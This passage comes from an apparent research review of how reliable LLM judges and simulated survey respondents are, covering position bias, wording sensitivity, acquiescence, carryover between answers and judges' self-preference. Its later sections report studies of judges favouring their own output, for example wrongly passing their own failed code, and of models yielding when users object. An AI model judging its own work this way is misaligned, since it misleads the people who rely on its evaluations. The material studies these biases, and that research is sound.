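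These results all assume that the two wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked that both versions of each pair allow the same answers and don't reverse the question, but they didn't ask people whether the pairs were equivalent. They tested only English prompts and no OpenAI models. They also had no human baseline. People's answers to surveys shift with wording too, so it is hard to say whether 18 points is worse than a human rater would do.

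Yagubyan also tried a second prompt on ten of the questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. That prompt did more than rephrase the original, because it added step-by-step instructions. On close questions, the majority verdict from 20 trials can also change by chance.

### Swapping the two answers

In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected more than 150,000 verdicts from 15 judges on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. Their main measure is position consistency, the share of pairs of answers for which a judge picks the same winner whichever answer comes first. On MT-Bench, position consistency ranged from 57% for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 82% for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

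Shi and colleagues also repeated a sample of the prompts three times and found that, for most judges, chance could not explain the changes. On DevBench, Claude 3 Haiku gave its most common verdict in 90% of repeats but picked the same winner in both orders for only 23% of pairs. The direction of the bias was less predictable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the later answer on DevBench.

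Verdicts changed more often when the answers were close in quality. A formula in *The Format is the Filter* (2026) helps to explain why. It scores a verdict from +2 (the answer shown first is much better) to −2 (the answer shown second is much better), and treats the score as a quality difference q plus a position preference b. If answer X appears first and then second, the two scores are:

v₁ = q + b
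v₂ = −q + b

Suppose b is 0.5, a mild preference for the first position. If X is much better, with q = 1.5, the score is +2 when X comes first and −1 when it comes second, so X wins in both orders. If X is only slightly better, with q = 0.2, the scores are +0.7 and +0.3, so whichever answer comes first wins. The same position preference decides the outcome only when the answers are close in quality.

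The evidence from Shi and colleagues is weaker than it looks, because they used the same verdicts to estimate both quality and consistency. They measured the quality gap as the distance between a model's win rate and 50%, counting every inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is consistent on 60% of pairs, the win rate can be at most 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%, so the gap can't exceed 30 points. A large gap therefore requires a consistent judge, so some of the correlation would appear even if the quality gap had no effect on consistency.

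In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 Guardian science articles and held the summaries to the same length so that they would be closely matched. When four judges had to choose a winner, swapping the order of the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

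The layout also affected which position the judge favoured. With the article at the start of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked whichever summary came first in both orders on 52% of pairs. With the article at the end, it did so on only 7%, and picked whichever came second in both orders on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. So position-bias figures measured with one prompt template, such as those from Norman and colleagues, may not hold for another.

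Newer judges are often much less sensitive to the order of the answers. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measured how often swapping the answers changed a judge's verdict, then subtracted the changes that also occurred when they repeated the same prompt. The difference was at most 6 verdicts in 100 for five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Zarei and colleagues used older judges and harder comparisons, which probably explains most of the difference between the two studies.

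A fairly recent judge may still favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, in tests on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second position in both orders on 794 pairs and the first position in both orders on one. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

Some of the bias in published figures comes from how testers read the judge's verdict. To save money, a tester can use the judge's probabilities for the first word of its reply instead of letting it write the reply. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that this method overstated position bias in every condition tested, by as much as 42 points. Some judges don't begin their reply with a verdict, and taking one from the first word anyway tends to select whichever answer came first.

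### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that ignored its instruction could still pass every test described so far. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tests for this by keeping 1,000 medical conversations and their replies fixed while reversing the meaning of the criterion. A judge that applied the criterion would reverse every verdict, but only 17% to 32% of the verdicts changed as they should. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

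A tester can also change the work being judged so that the right verdict is obvious. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) uses a program to damage a copy of a good answer by cutting off the ending, shuffling the sentences, altering the numbers, removing names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences. The judge then compares the original with the damaged copy in both orders. The original should always win, so nobody has to label anything.

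KC tested one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten original answers in each of four languages. That gave 200 verdicts per language.

| Language | Original preferred, excluding ties | Same verdict in both orders | Padded copy preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

The judge did worst in Swahili, where it gave the same verdict in both orders less than half the time. It still preferred the original in about two-thirds of the cases where it chose a winner, so KC's comparison to flipping a coin goes too far.

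KC also combines accuracy, consistency and bias into one reliability score, which is 0.714 for Hindi and 0.550 for Swahili. The gap is 16.4 points, though KC calls it 23 points (the Swahili score is 23% lower than the Hindi score). The gap in accuracy is slightly larger, at 17.5 points, which contradicts KC's argument that accuracy alone understates the gap.

Ten answers per language are too few to support much of a ranking. For padding, for instance, 10 of 40 verdicts were wrong in Hindi and 3 of 40 in English. The damage may also differ between languages, because the program finds names partly by looking for capital letters. Hindi and Arabic don't have capitals, so some of the damaged copies in those languages may have barely changed. The method is easy to repeat with more answers, but it only covers crude faults, and a judge that notices a missing ending could still miss a subtle factual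 error.

Lukassen and colleagues padded answers too. The five 2026 judges tended to give padded answers lower marks, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo gave them higher marks. Penalizing padding can also lead to errors, because a judge may reject the better answer for being wordy.

### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the RAND Corporation built the *Judge Reliability Harness*, a free program that runs several of these tests on any judge. It can change an answer's spacing or indentation, paraphrase it, lengthen or shorten it, submit it several times unchanged, or rewrite it so that the correct verdict reverses. A person can review each altered answer before the judge sees it.

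They tried four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on three sets of written answers. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. For HarmBench and FORTRESS, the judges decide whether a reply is harmful or helps with misuse, mostly by answering yes/no questions. No judge did well on everything, and scores were lowest on Persuade, in line with the *JudgeSense* result for 1-to-5 ratings.

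Dev and colleagues' figures, averaged here over the four judges, only partly support their conclusion that layout changes do more harm than paraphrasing.

| Benchmark | Unchanged copies | Changed line breaks, spaces or indentation | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 38% | 35%, 53%, 40% | 60% |
| HarmBench | 68% | 62%, 55%, 50% | 72% |
| FORTRESS | 83% | 73%, 83%, 80% | 58% |

These percentages measure how often a judge matches an expected label, so a judge that disagrees with the label from the start fails every test, even if its verdict never changes. The unchanged copies are therefore the natural comparison, as repeats are in *JudgeSense*. Compared with those copies, layout changes lower the score by 6 to 18 points on HarmBench, but make little difference or seem to help on Persuade. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowers the score far more than layout changes do. These comparisons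 are still rough, because most tests used only 10 to 16 items and one item can move a judge's score by up to 10 points.

The program can also edit the record of an AI agent's actions. Dev and colleagues inserted violations of the scoring criteria into 16 records from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents, and checked whether the judges noticed. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, caught 11, and the other three judges caught 14 each. The researchers also edited records to meet the criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 12 of these 16, and the other judges recognised 15 each. Good tests of this kind took a lot of human work, because people had to correct 14 of the 16 records with inserted violations.

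### What averaging repairs and what it leaves

Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes a constant position preference. In the formula above, (v₁ − v₂) / 2 equals q, and b cancels. The cancellation is only approximate if the preference varies or if scores reach the end of the scale, as when a judge that would give +2.5 can only give +2.

Removing position bias doesn't necessarily make a judge much more accurate. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing text. Averaging the probabilities over both orders of the options eliminated the models' position bias and doubled the computation, but changed their accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

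Swapping the order can also reveal that a judge has no stable preference. Zarei and colleagues let judges answer "equal" and had them write an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on points such as fluency. Together these changes cut the disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. But the judges picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and called the summaries equal both times in 51% to 67%. "Equal" may be the right answer for closely matched summaries, but without human verdicts we can't tell whether the judges missed real differences.

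Repeating a prompt and taking the majority verdict reduces chance variation. In Yagubyan's data, a single trial matched the majority of 50 trials 87% of the time, and it took a majority vote of 11 trials to raise that to 95%. For questions with flip rates of 10% or more, it took 15 trials to reach even 90%. But the majority verdict is only the one the judge gives most often. If a judge picks the wrong answer to a question 70% of the time, a majority of 11 votes is wrong about 92% of the time, so repetition makes the result more consistent but less accurate.

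Averaging over several wordings should limit the influence of any one of them, though *JudgeSense* didn't test this. It should help most with ratings, where rewording usually moves the answer by one point. Averaging matters less when a tester compares two chatbots under the same instruction, because a wording that lowers every rating by half a point doesn't change the difference between the chatbots. With a fixed pass mark of 4, however, that wording would cause more answers to fail.

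None of these averages removes an error that the judge makes under every order and wording, such as a preference for long answers. Averaging also isn't designed to stop people from deliberately manipulating judges. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), the four judges were right on only 60% to 69% of JudgeBench pairs even when swapping the answers didn't change their preference. When swapping did change it, their original verdicts were right 47% to 51% of the time, about the same as guessing.

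## Experiments that change how a simulated respondent is asked

A judge should give the same verdict however a tester words the instruction, but a simulated respondent's answers should sometimes change with how a question is asked, because people's answers do. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a Gallup poll from September 1997 that asked half of the respondents whether Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy and then whether Al Gore was, and asked the other half in the opposite order. For Clinton, 50% said yes when his question came first and 57% when it came second. For Gore, 68% said yes when his question came first and 60% when it came second. A simulated sample that gave Clinton 50% in both orders would be stable, but seven points too low for the half asked about Gore first.

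The human baseline in these experiments is the change in people's answers when a question is asked differently. The model's answers should change in the same direction and by the same amount. For example, if reversing the order of the options moves people's answers by seven points, it should move the model's by seven points too, and if it has no effect on people's answers, it should have none on the model's.

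Testers usually look for a change in the probabilities a model gives its answers, but some models' probabilities are too extreme to show a change the size of the one seen in people. Kang asked the small model Qwen3-4B pairs of questions in both orders and recorded the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". These were close to 0 or 1 for 17 of 18 pairs when Kang asked directly, and for 7 of 8 when the model played a survey respondent. Probabilities this extreme can't move from 50% to 57%, but a shift of that size could still appear across a thousand simulated people with different backgrounds if about seventy of them changed their answer.

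Kang had hoped to test for a subtler human pattern. In the Gallup poll, question order changed both politicians' ratings, but the share of people who gave different answers about the two men was nearly the same, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other. Earlier researchers found the same near-equality across 72 datasets. Kang learned little from the test with Qwen3-4B, because the model's probabilities were so extreme and because changing the answer labels changed several of the results.

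### Reversed and relabelled options

In an early study, *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues altered American survey questions in ways known to shift people's answers. They checked whether answers from models of the GPT-3 and Llama 2 generation moved in the same direction, but didn't compare the size of the shifts. According to Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), those models reacted to the changes but in no consistent pattern. In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner reported that models' survey answers depended on the order and labels of the options, and that models tended to favour whichever option was labelled A.

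Later models still had such biases, though often different ones. *QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises tests in which all nine models chose an option more often when it came last. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same answer more than 20 times as often when it was last as when it was first. When the order of the options was reversed, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 69% of its answers, Llama 3.3 70B kept 50% and Llama 3.1 8B kept only 8%. Kreutner and colleagues say larger models were more robust, but Mistral 7B, a tenth the size of Llama 3.3 70B, kept more of its answers than the larger model did on five of the eight changes they tried.

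*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of reading a model's answers to questions from the World Values Survey: the probability of each option's label, the likelihood of its full text, and a count of sampled replies. Answers varied considerably with all three methods when the researchers reversed the labels, swapped letters for numbers and changed the style of the prompt.

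Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, found much smaller changes. They gave 17 models statements from 15 questionnaires about authoritarian attitudes and measured how often each model gave an authoritarian answer. When they reversed the options, the models' overall rates correlated at 0.93 with the original rates and rose by an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the models wrote free replies, which judges rated, the correlation was 0.73 and the rates fell by 0.03.

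These are averages for whole models, so many individual answers could have changed in opposite directions without affecting them. Questionnaires of this kind also mix statements for and against authoritarianism, which helps cancel out any bias towards one end of the scale. The result is reassuring for someone who wants one score per model over many questions, but we can infer little from it about a pollster's single question on, say, a sugar tax.

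In Einwiller and colleagues' data, stability was also a poor guide to validity. The multiple-choice scores barely changed, but their correlation with how often the same models expressed authoritarian views in realistic writing tasks was 0.01. The correlation was 0.65 for the less stable free replies, although with only 14 models the true value could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.91.

### Do models lean towards "yes"?

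People tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, a habit that survey researchers call acquiescence. Braun cites an estimate that it affects about 10% of answers. Tjuatja and colleagues had tested models for it with 176 questions, but they added phrases such as "wouldn't you say", and a "yes" to a negative question can be ambiguous. Braun therefore put about 7,600 questions about legal texts to five models in five ways:

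- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?" (valid or void)
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agreement: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Negated agreement: "Don't you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagreement: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

In English, all five models chose the first option ("valid" in this example) less often when choosing it meant answering "yes" than when they picked between two neutral words. An acquiescent person would do the opposite. Braun concludes that the English answers lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, and finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

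The results from the disagreement phrasing don't support that conclusion. Braun compares the number of "no" answers with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version, but answering "no" to "do you disagree" means choosing the first option. In the neutral version, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times and the second 479 times. If it had been perfectly consistent, it would have answered "no" 2,915 times, which Braun's comparison would count as a 509% increase.

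A measure from Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, avoids this. It adds the share of "yes" answers to a question and to its opposite, then subtracts 100%. A consistent respondent scores zero, a positive score is a lean to "yes" and a negative score is a lean to "no". Applied to Braun's English counts, it gives:

| Model | First option, neutral | "Yes" to "do you agree" | "Yes" to "do you disagree" | Lean, in points |
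|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 67% | 59% | +26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 42% | 78% | +20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 75% | 53% | +28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 38% | 92% | +30 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 57% | −2 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean towards "yes" in English, and GPT-4o hardly leans either way. In Polish all five lean towards "yes", by 7 to 62 points, and in German the scores run from −15 to +34. The yes/no format therefore made the English answers more negative about the text than a neutral choice did, even though most models said "yes" too often when compared with their answers to the opposite question.

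Some of the lean toward "yes" may come from models misreading "do you disagree". The prompts always offered "Yes" before "No", so a preference for the first option would look the same as a preference for "yes". The questions were about legal texts and most had a right answer, whereas surveys usually ask for opinions.

### Separating the word, its place and its meaning

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possibilities in ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 moral dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The models gave their own views rather than simulating anyone, so the results concern the format of the question. Huang asked whether the models approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, printing "yes" first in half of the trials and "no" first in the rest.

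With its reasoning switched off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed an action 91 percentage points less often when that meant answering "yes" to "approve" than when it meant answering "no" to "oppose". Huang's figures imply a gap of 49 points when "no" was printed first. The average of the two gaps, 70 points, is the model's bias towards the word "no". Half the difference between them, 21 points, is its bias towards whichever word comes last.

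A model might also prefer to give the affirmative verdict, whatever word expresses it. To check, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with letters and varied which letter stood for which verdict and which came first. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such preference. GPT-5.6 Luna, with reasoning off, had the strongest, at 0.42 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, even though its gap in the yes/no test was only 8 points. This preference is the closest result in Huang's data to human acquiescence, and the usual test, which asks the opposite question, would have missed it.

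Every model had at least one of these biases in every setting Huang tried. More reasoning cut Sonnet 4.5's yes/no gap by 70 points, but only reduced Luna's preference for the affirmative verdict from 0.42 to 0.22.

Huang and Zhang found much smaller leans in ten recent models. On short moral stories, none leaned by more than 6.6 points in either direction before anyone challenged its answer. When a user objected, the balance usually moved towards "no", by up to 26 points. The initial leans may be small largely because most models gave the same verdict on most of the stories every time. Huang showed that format matters mainly when a model is close to undecided. Gemini 3 Flash seemed unaffected by the yes/no format, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted model suggested two large, opposing biases. GPT-5.4-mini was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas and still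 barely shifted, which is far better evidence of stability. Testers should therefore look for bias on questions that divide the simulated population.

Letting the model answer in its own words avoids the yes/no format. Huang had a second model classify the free replies, and 97.5% of them contained a clear decision. Two classifying models from different companies agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored. The views taken from these replies correlated at 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales.

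### Checks that need little or no human data

Without a human survey, a tester can still check whether simulated answers fit together. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, asked nine models to rate how harmful various claims might be to particular groups, on a six-point scale. Each model answered as a man, as a woman and as an average person. If men give a claim 2 and women give it 4, the average can't be 5. The rule is:

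average = q × men's rating + (1 − q) × women's rating

In the weak test, q must lie between 0 and 1 for a set share of the claims on a topic, but it can vary from claim to claim. In the strong test, the same q must fit all of them, as it would if the average always described the same population.

The main results cover six models, four divisive topics and four wordings of the "average person" prompt, or 96 combinations. Twelve combinations passed the weak test when it required 80% of claims to fit, and only two passed at 90%. Nineteen combinations passed the strong test. Even with the requirement lowered to 70%, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini each passed the weak test in only one combination, while Llama 3 passed it with all four wordings on LGBTQ issues. Mistral Large did well on claims about Black Americans but failed the strong test on every topic.

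A model can fail the weak test because of random variation alone. Suppose a model gives men, women and the average person the same opinions, apart from random variation. Each of the three ratings is equally likely to be the middle one, so the average person's rating falls between the other two only a third of the time. This may explain some of GPT-5-mini's failures, because its ratings for men and women on abortion differed by only 0.1 points on average. It did better on the strong test, which allows for random variation.

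The second check compares the gap between men and women with what a tester would expect, which is no gap on trivial claims such as "A circle is round" and a clear one on abortion. No model met both expectations. The three versions of GPT-3.5 produced gaps of 2 to 3.4 points on abortion, but also produced gaps on the trivial claims. GPT-4 produced none on the trivial claims and almost none on abortion. Compared with a small set of human ratings, GPT-4 and the five other models outside the GPT-3.5 family understated the gap on abortion by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

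Fixing one fault in a simulated respondent can worsen another. After Neumann and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims, the model met their expectations about gender gaps on every topic, but its score on the weak test fell from 44% to 19%. A tester who needs an average can avoid this particular contradiction by calculating the average from the simulated men's and women's answers instead of asking the model for it.

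### How one answer changes the next

In a survey with several questions, the model's earlier answers may stay in the conversation and affect later ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured this in 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Armstrong wrote six yes/no questions about each of 120 subjects, which were activities, foods, animals and social groups. Two of the questions about chess were "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong paired each question with every other question about the same subject, in both orders, which gave 30 pairs per subject and 3,600 in all. In the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, Armstrong told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then inserted "Yes"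 or "No" as the model's own answer to the first question and measured its answer to the second. The two versions of each conversation differed only in that word, so it must have caused any difference in the second answer.

The measure is the shift in log-odds. If P(yes) and P(no) are the model's probabilities for the second answer,

log-odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 80% after a forced "Yes" and 50% after a forced "No". The log-odds are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the shift is +1.39. The same shift would move a confident model only from 92.5% to 98%. Log-odds can therefore reveal an influence that changes very few recorded answers. This matters because the instruction-tuned models, which were trained further to follow instructions, were often very confident. When asked the second question on its own, they were at least 99% sure of their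 answer for about two-thirds of the tested pairs.

In 21 of the 22 models, forcing the answer to the first question changed the probability of a "yes" to the second by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the change was 71 points. Surprisingly, in 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a "Yes" to the first question made a "yes" to the second less likely on most question pairs.

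Some influence is appropriate in a simulated survey. Someone who calls chess a sport is probably more likely than average to call it physically demanding, and less likely to call it mainly a hobby. The right shift is therefore positive for some pairs and negative for others. Armstrong had no human answers to the same questions, so the study can't show which models shifted too much or in the wrong direction.

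### The direction inside the model

For each word of a text, a language model holds a long list of numbers that its layers update in turn. Armstrong recorded the list at the forced "Yes" and at the forced "No" and subtracted one from the other. The difference, called a direction, is how the numbers change when "No" becomes "Yes". When two questions had more similar directions, the shift between them tended to be more positive. In each model, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.85 on subjects that Armstrong had not used to choose the layer.

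The directions for different questions also had a large part in common. Armstrong averaged them into a single direction per model, then removed it by holding the list's value along that direction constant in both conversations. This left at most 17% of the effect in any model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in every instruction-tuned model.

Removing the direction sometimes did other damage. Gemma 2 27B became far worse at predicting ordinary text, which Armstrong mostly fixed by leaving the first token of the conversation unchanged. Even then, two Qwen3 models changed their answers to 34% and 40% of questions asked on their own. The direction seems to carry part of a model's general tendency to say "yes" or "no".

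In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, changing only the system prompt reversed the influence of the first answer on the second. A forced "Yes" made a later "yes" more likely on just 12% of pairs with the survey prompt, but on 81% with a prompt describing a helpful assistant. Armstrong traced the reversal to the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. The direction still predicted the shifts under the new prompt, but the heads that had mattered most now pushed the second answer the opposite way. In five other models, largely the same heads had the same effect under both prompts. Armstrong does not show why this prompt causes the reversal in this model.

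A behavioural test could have found the jump from 12% to 81%, but it couldn't have shown that the earlier answer was still present in a similar form and that a later step had changed. The removal experiment also shows that the direction carries the effect, whereas a correlation might have meant only that similar questions get similar answers. The practical lesson for testers is to measure the influence of earlier answers with the exact system prompt the survey will use. Researchers can get this kind of evidence only from models whose internals they can access, and it can't show whether an answer resembles a person's.

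Armstrong didn't test the effect in a real survey simulation. It could matter a lot, because Kreutner and colleagues recommend putting a whole questionnaire in one prompt by default, which is much cheaper and took one request instead of 16 in their test. Asking each question in a new conversation would stop earlier answers from influencing later ones, but a sample simulated that way could not reproduce the seven points that Clinton gained by coming second.

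## Experiments on judging one's own work and describing oneself

Developers often use the same language model, or two models from the same company, to write answers and to judge them. For example, a company comparing its new chatbot with three rivals may use its own best model as the judge. If that judge has a self-preference, a tendency to rate its own output higher than its quality warrants, the company's chatbot gets an unfair advantage, even if the judge rates the rivals accurately.

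Research on this topic often treats three separate questions as one. The first is whether a judge favours its own output when the prompt doesn't say who wrote it. The second is whether the judge changes its score when the prompt calls the work its own, whether or not it is. The third is whether a model can report on itself, for instance by picking out a text it wrote or rating its own state. These questions need separate experiments, because a judge could fail to recognise its own text and still give a higher score to anything labelled "yours".

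### Recognition and familiarity

Two explanations of self-preference date from 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued that models favour their own text partly because they recognise it. According to Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that models could to some extent tell their own text from other text, that further training made them very good at this, and that recognition was correlated with a preference for their own text. Davidson and colleagues used different prompts and found no consistent recognition. Their models claimed to have written whichever answer seemed best.

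That result weakens the recognition argument. If a model answers both "which is better?" and "which is yours?" by picking the answer it rates higher, its choices will match even if it doesn't recognise its own writing.

Models are better at recognizing their own writing when they can compare two texts. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked their own text from a pair about 80% of the time or more on every dataset. When shown one text at a time, most models scored much closer to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Llama 3.1 8B did significantly worse than guessing on several sets of pairs, so it could tell the texts apart to some extent but tended to choose the wrong one as its own. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested models on a harder task, identifying which of ten models had written a text. They were right about 10% of the time, no better than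 chance.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025; first released in 2024) proposed instead that judges favour their own writing because it is familiar to them. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a model finds a text. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. Four of the six judges they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For those four, whether the judge had written the answer itself mattered little when the difference in perplexity was the same. But Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which showed by far the strongest self-preference.

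### When the judge's answer really is better

A judge may prefer its own answer because the answer is better. In *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz (2026) had four models compare dictionary definitions without telling them who wrote each one. Some definitions came from the same four models and the rest from five English dictionaries. The researchers reported self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points, but if one model wrote the clearest definitions, even a perfect judge would often pick them.

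Human verdicts don't fully solve this problem. Wataoka and colleagues used people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers and defined bias as:

P(judge picks its own answer | people prefer that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer | people prefer the other answer)

GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other, so its bias score, the difference between these rates, was 0.52. An unbiased judge could score even higher, because people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs and voters sometimes make mistakes. Suppose GPT-4's answer was truly better in 95% of pairs, and voters picked the better answer 90% of the time, which roughly fits the MT-Bench readers. They would then vote against GPT-4 in 14% of pairs, and about two-thirds of those votes would be mistakes. A judge that was always right would agree with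 99% of the votes for GPT-4's answer but only 32% of the votes against it, giving it a bias score of 0.67.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided human mistakes by using criteria that a program can check. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that the code has to pass. They counted how often a judge marked a failed criterion as met, then divided the rate for the judge's own output by the average rate for output from unrelated models:

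self-preference ratio = (wrong passes for own failures) / (wrong passes for unrelated models' failures)

A judge with no self-preference has a ratio of 1. On the programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, about 6 for GPT-oss-120B, about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and just under 1 for Gemma 3 12B. On IFEval, which has simple instructions such as "no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges were clearly above 1.

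The figure of 20 is less alarming than it looks. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so it rarely passed other models' faulty code, and dividing by that very small rate produces a large ratio. The tests that GPT-5's own code failed were probably also the hard ones, and GPT-5 may still have the misunderstanding that caused a bug when it checks the code. Pombal and colleagues say the bias persists after they control for difficulty, but the main ratio doesn't include this control.

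The study also found much stronger self-preference when judges chose between two answers than when they checked answers against criteria, which fits the evidence that models recognise their own text best when comparing two texts.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, dealt with difficulty directly. They took questions that a judge had got wrong and measured how often it preferred its own wrong answer to another model's better one. They then replaced the judge's answer with a wrong answer from a third model and asked again. A judge that is merely confused by the question should pick the wrong answer about as often in both cases. The self-preference is the difference:

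surplus = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

On the exam questions in MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62%. This was 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers, which implies about 43% for those. Without the replacement, the whole 62% would have been attributed to self-preference.

Across nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty and the remaining 10.4% to possible bias. About half of the results lost statistical significance. On news summaries, which Panickssery and colleagues had also used, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior summary than an inferior summary by another model.

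The reduction varied widely between experiments. The 89.6% appears from the paper's table to be the average of the percentage reductions in 50 experiments, excluding the four on news summaries. If a judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own, the reduction was more than 100%, which offset real self-preference in other experiments. Capping every reduction at 100% would lower the average to about 85%. The surplus was still above ten points in 12 of the 50 experiments, nine of which involved Qwen2.5 models. Some of these figures are based on few questions, because a strong model makes few mistakes. For example, Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point surplus in mathematics is based on only 20 questions.

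The replacement answer could also have been less convincing than the judge's own wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less certain results. Their judges were mostly from the generation of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead compared answers of roughly equal quality, so they could use all of a judge's answers, not just its mistakes. Two other models scored 20 models' answers to 100 questions, and Yang and colleagues treated two answers as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each judge picked its own answer from these pairs whichever answer came first. They then subtracted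 a baseline, the rate at which the judge picked a designated answer in both orders when neither answer was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured its own answers (0.741 − 0.434 = +0.307), while Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229). Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' and three had scores close to zero.

The baseline can't remove a judge's general preferences about style, although they say it does. Their formula designates each outside answer in turn, so the baseline is always half the share of outside pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. A judge that likes long answers and writes long answers would still get a high score. A score near zero can also mean that the judge is useless. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.001 because it hardly ever picked the same answer in both orders.

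### Story elements with no writing style

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed writing style from the experiment. It gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and asked each to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this 30 times. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

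Every model chose from the same sentences, so familiar wording couldn't sway a judge. The selections still differed enough for a simple program to identify which model made them 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than everyone else's. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. Chae and colleagues therefore fitted this model:

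score = constant + β × (1 if the judge made the selection, otherwise 0) + judge + selector + selection

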